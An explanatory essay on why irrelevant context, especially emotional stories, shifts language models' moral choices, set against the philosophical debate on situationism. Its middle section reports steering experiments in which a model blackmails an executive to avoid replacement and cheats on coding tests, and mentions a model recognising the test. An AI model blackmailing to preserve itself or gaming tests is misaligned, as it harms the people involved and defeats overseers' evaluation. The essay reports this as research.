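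A confirmed shift would have at least four possible explanations. Word associations from the story might carry over into the answer. The model might be predicting what a certain kind of person would do, or how a certain kind of text would continue. The story might activate an internal representation of an emotion, which influences the choice. Or the model's values might themselves depend on context. More than one explanation could be true.

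### Words that leak into the answer

GPT-4o continued the text "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this *semantic leakage* in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. They wrote 109 prompts that each contained an unrelated concept, such as a colour, an animal or a job, and paired each one with a control prompt that left the concept out. They then used software to measure which of the two endings was closer in meaning to the concept. Without leakage, the prompt with the concept should produce the closer ending half the time. Across 13 models, it did so in 61% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and the software. Two people who didn't know the study's purpose also compared the endings for Llama-3-70B, and their judgments gave a figure of 67%.

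Some examples look like pure association. After a sentence about someone giving a project "the green light", GPT-3.5 made an envelope bright green, although the idiom has nothing to do with colour. Leakage was about as common when the concept was in Hebrew or Chinese and the rest of the prompt was in English, so it doesn't depend on the spelling of particular words. The Llama models leaked most at temperature 0, so the effect isn't sampling noise.

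Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, looked for the same effect in emotional tone, which they call *expression leakage*. They put a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant sentence before each of 60 sentence openings, such as "The painting reveals". When the first sentence described a woman receiving an angry phone call, a small Llama model wrote that the painting revealed a dark secret about her husband's past. When she had only checked her watch, the model wrote that it revealed a faint message.

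A program trained on Twitter posts scored the tone of each ending. In 12 Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, an emotional first sentence moved the score towards its own tone in 65% to 77% of cases, where 50% would mean no leakage. Unpleasant sentences generally leaked more than pleasant ones. Shaw and colleagues also found larger effects from unpleasant stories.

These percentages count every movement in the right direction, however small, so they don't show how far the tone moved. Köprü and colleagues also compared adding an emotional sentence with adding none, although they had neutral sentences available. A dark secret is also a sensible way to continue a story that begins with an angry phone call, so the models may have been following the plot.

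Shaw and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the moral shifts they found are just expression leakage. After unpleasant stories, the models tended to choose the decent action slightly less often, but they condemned other people's acts more often. If the models had come to care more or less about moral rules, both rates should have moved in the same direction. Leakage would explain why they didn't. Ignoring a victim and calling an act wrong are both unpleasant things to write, so both would become more likely if unpleasant text simply makes unpleasant content more likely.

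This isn't conclusive. A person in a bad mood might also be less helpful and more critical, so an emotional explanation fits too. The drop in decent choices was small in most models, and the story appeared in different parts of the prompt in the two tests.

### Predicting what a person would do

A language model first learns by predicting how texts continue, and texts are full of people whose experiences affect what they do next. In the reasoning about the untidy roommate that Shaw and colleagues quote, for example, Qwen3-4B predicts someone's behaviour instead of working out the right choice.

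Shaw and colleagues suggest that training text may rarely show people behaving well under bad conditions, since writers often use a bad experience to excuse bad conduct. A model that has learned this pattern would predict worse behaviour after an unpleasant story. If so, training a model to give probable answers partly conflicts with training it to give ethical ones.

The explanation is plausible, but Shaw and colleagues didn't measure how common such stories are in training data, and a single piece of written reasoning only illustrates it. Written reasoning can also leave out whatever determined the answer. If the explanation is correct, the shift mainly shows what the model expects of people. That would still matter if the model acts on the same expectation when it makes its own choices.

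### Emotion concepts inside a model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an older model, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word. They then recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that were common in neutral dialogues. The result is an *emotion vector*, a pattern of activations that represents an emotion concept such as desperation.

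To test whether these vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activations or subtracted them as it ran, a technique called *steering*. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would be chosen 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% of the time with "hostile" added.

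The researchers attached the emotion to the activity itself, so this study is less like a distractor study than it seems. If the model represents an activity as blissful, it has a reason to prefer that activity, whereas a photograph of garbage gives it no reason to ignore an injured stranger.

Two other experiments tested actions. In one, the model worked as a company's email assistant and discovered that it was about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In the other, it had to write a program that would add up a list of numbers faster than any honest method could. It could cheat with a formula that passed the tests but would give wrong sums for other lists. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or cheated, with all steering at the same moderate strength:

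| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |

These effects are very large. Disturbing the model doesn't fully explain them, because adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Anthropic ran the blackmail test on an earlier version of the model because the final version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone.

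The researchers inserted the vectors directly, so the study doesn't show that an unrelated story would have the same effect. Their closest test compared two messages from a user planning an anniversary party, identical except that one said things had been "really hard" lately and the other "really good". The "happy" vector remained somewhat less active after "hard" throughout the shared text, and the gap was pronounced just before the model's reply. But trouble in a marriage is relevant to advice about an anniversary party, so this comparison didn't test a task-irrelevant input.

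Sofroniew and colleagues also found no sign of a lasting mood. The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion mattered for the next few words, although the model could look back at earlier text when needed. The same vectors were active for users, fictional characters and the assistant, which suggests they are part of how the model represents characters in general. The emotional explanation may therefore be a more detailed version of the previous one, in which the model uses emotion vectors to predict what a person would do.

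A direct test would measure the vectors after an unpleasant story and after a matched neutral one, then remove the difference just before the model answers. If the moral shift disappears, the vectors probably caused it. This test requires access to the model's activations, which outside researchers have only for open models. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) describes how to build similar vectors for one of these, Gemma 2 9B.

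### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about further experiments, though only roughly, because several causes may be at work at once:

| Explanation | New measures | Stronger doses | Telling the model to ignore the story | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words leak | The shift reverses if the decent option has the more unpleasant wording | More unpleasant words have more effect, even in a jumbled list | Little change | The tone changes more than the actions do |
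| The model predicts a person | The shift shrinks if the story is about someone else | The effect depends on what the story reveals about the person | The shift shrinks if the prompt truthfully says the story was chosen at random | The shift appears only when the model is playing that person |
| An emotion representation intervenes | The shift survives rewording but differs between, say, anger and sadness | The effect may rise and then fall | The shift remains unless the instruction also changes the representation | Actions can change without any emotional language |
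| Values depend on context | The shift appears wherever the same value is at stake | The effect grows as the context becomes more extreme | The shift remains | Actions change along with judgments |

A researcher could test the first prediction about wording by describing the decent option in the hit-and-run in unpleasant words, such as kneeling in the dirt and pressing on a bleeding wound, and the other option in pleasant ones, such as driving home through the evening sunshine. If an unpleasant story then makes the model *more* likely to help, word associations are the most likely cause.

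The evidence on the effect of instructions is weak. Köprü and colleagues told six models to ignore irrelevant information, and on the handwritten prompts the leakage rate fell in two models, rose in two and stayed the same in two. Shaw and colleagues' general warning also made little difference. We would expect these results from leakage, but neither instruction told the model which part of the prompt was irrelevant.

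Shaw and colleagues didn't vary the intensity or number of their distractors, so the only evidence on dose comes from steering. Adding a little of the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but adding more made it less common. At the highest strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten. A distractor study that uses several intensities should therefore record every kind of harmful choice, because counting only blackmail could make it look as if extreme anger had made the model safer.

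An emotional cause may also not show in a model's written answers. When the researchers added "desperate" in the programming task, the model cheated every time, but its text showed no clear signs of emotion. A calm explanation is therefore poor evidence that an emotion representation did not influence the model's choice.

A change in values is the hardest explanation to establish. One way to test for it is to measure how much the model would give up to help someone. Suppose it would accept an hour's delay to help the victim after a neutral story, but only 20 minutes after an unpleasant one. If it would also give up less money, effort and safety, both in tasks it carries out and in hypothetical questions, then it is reasonable to say that the model gives less weight to helping after an unpleasant story.

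### Whether trivial circumstances disprove character

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. In a 1972 study, the psychologists Isen and Levin left a dime in the coin return of a public phone for some callers. Each caller then saw a stranger drop a folder of papers. Of the 16 who found a dime, 14 helped, compared with 1 of the 25 who didn't. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, used results like this to argue that, to put it crudely, "people typically lack character".

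This view is called *situationism*. Doris accepts that people behave consistently when the same situation recurs. For example, someone might always help after finding a dime and never help otherwise. Doris calls these narrow dispositions "local" traits, and argues that the evidence doesn't support broad traits such as compassion, which should hold across very different situations. The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further and wrote that there may be no such thing as character, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016).

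Situationists also cite more famous experiments. In one, people heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. In one of Stanley Milgram's studies, 65% of participants obeyed orders to give what they believed were lethal electric shocks. But a calm stranger is some evidence that nothing is wrong, and an order from an authority is a reason to act, even if a bad one. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argue that people in such situations are confused and afraid of embarrassment. Only the dime experiment closely resembles adding a photograph of garbage to an unrelated task.

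The dime study, which situationists cite, is also doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions problems in replicating it, but adds that many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. Given the replication failures in social priming, those studies offer only modest support unless independent, preregistered studies find the pattern too. Philip Zimbardo's prison experiment, which situationists have also cited, has attracted enough criticism that some people want it removed from textbooks. Webber argues that two of the five kinds of experiment that philosophers cite against character should be discounted.

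Critics have also questioned whether laboratory studies of bystanders reflect real life. In an analysis of 219 security-camera recordings of public conflicts in three countries, at least one bystander intervened 91% of the time. This is encouraging for victims but weaker evidence of individual character, because on average about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened.

Other critics accept the data but dispute the conclusion. Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, argues that the experimental situations are inadequate tests of character traits. Kamtekar (2004), in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, argues that the experiments test for dispositions to behave in stereotypical ways, isolated from how people reason. On the traditional view, a virtue is a disposition to respond appropriately to one's situation, so someone's behaviour may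 look erratic to an observer but make sense given their own goals and values.

The most common reply is that virtue is rare. Aristotle thought most people avoid wrongdoing because they fear punishment, so a theory of virtue can still hold even if most people fail a test of virtue. Some philosophers compare virtue to a skill that takes long practice. Philosophers who reply this way defend virtue as an ideal but concede much of what situationists say about ordinary people.

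For language models, the reply means that one model's sensitivity to trivial details doesn't show that every model must be sensitive to them. But there is little evidence that any single model has a general skill of this kind. After an unpleasant story, GPT-4.1's own choices in clear-cut scenarios hardly changed, but its judgments of other people became much harsher. A model that is steady in one kind of task but easily swayed in another fits Doris's description of local traits quite well.

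Doris also discusses the defence that virtue is mainly a way of seeing what matters in a situation, and can be reliable even if behaviour isn't. Kilov and colleagues found that newer models listed similar moral considerations with and without a distractor, which would count as reliability in this sense. Doris replies that it would be strange to praise someone for admirable moral perceptions when their behaviour is only average. The same objection would apply to a model whose decisions a company relies on.

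Researchers can investigate this question more directly in models than in people. Each person in the dime study faced only one of the two situations, so the results show an average difference between groups, but not how any one person would have behaved in the other situation. A researcher can put the same model in both situations thousands of times, and in many other situations.

### Values that vary with reasons

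A model with stable values can still make different choices in different situations. Most people think it is right to lie to a violent man who asks where his victim is hiding. If a model is truthful in ordinary conversation but lies in this emergency, we could still call honesty one of its stable values, because protecting the victim is a stronger reason. But a photograph of garbage has no bearing on whether the model should lie, so if it lies more often after seeing one, the variation is arbitrary.

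The model's own explanation can't settle which kind of variation this is, because a model can write a plausible reason for almost any choice. It is better to have blind raters decide in advance which facts count as reasons, then vary those facts and the distractor separately. For the hit-and-run, a simple statistical model is

log odds of helping = a + b × paramedic + d × garbage + e × paramedic × garbage,

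where "paramedic" and "garbage" are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Here b measures the response to a good reason, and d measures the arbitrary push from the photograph. The last term, e, shows whether the photograph changes how much the model responds to the paramedic.

Suppose a = 2, b = −1.5, d = −0.5 and e = 1. The probabilities of helping are then:

| | No paramedic | Paramedic present |
|---|---|---|
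| No garbage | 88% | 62% |
| Garbage | 82% | 73% |

The paramedic's arrival lowers the probability of helping by 26 percentage points without the garbage but by only 9 with it. This weaker response is a more serious fault than the 6-point drop from the garbage alone, because the model responds less to a fact that should matter. A study that tested the photograph only without the paramedic would have missed it.

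If the raters disagree about whether a fact is a reason to answer differently, the researcher can report how the answers change without calling the change a fault.

### One score, a range or a rule

It is reasonable to report a model's values as a single score if its answers hardly vary across contexts. A single score is also reasonable if the variation comes from something the researcher can remove, such as the emotional wording of the options, but the score should then come from the corrected test.

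If irrelevant context moves the model's choices, a range is more informative than a single rate. A researcher might report that the model helps in 96% of cases when the question stands alone, and in 88% to 97% of cases across 50 unrelated stories. The researcher also has to explain how they chose the stories, because the lowest and highest results tend to move further apart as the number of stories grows. Giving the range of the middle 90% of results largely avoids this problem.

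If the answers vary with reasons, both a single score and a range can mislead. Suppose a model tells the truth in 99% of ordinary conversations and in 10% of emergencies where a lie would save a life. The same model would score about 90% for honesty on a test with 10% emergencies and about 55% on a test with 50% emergencies. It is clearer to state the rule that the model tells the truth unless a lie would prevent serious harm.

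A rule can also describe arbitrary variation, such as a model condemning more acts after unpleasant text. Such a rule can help someone decide where to deploy the model, but it isn't a moral principle. The researcher should test either kind of rule on cases that weren't used to find it, because with enough contexts it is easy to find a rule that fits by accident. If the rule predicts the new cases no better than the model's average, the researcher should drop it and report the range.
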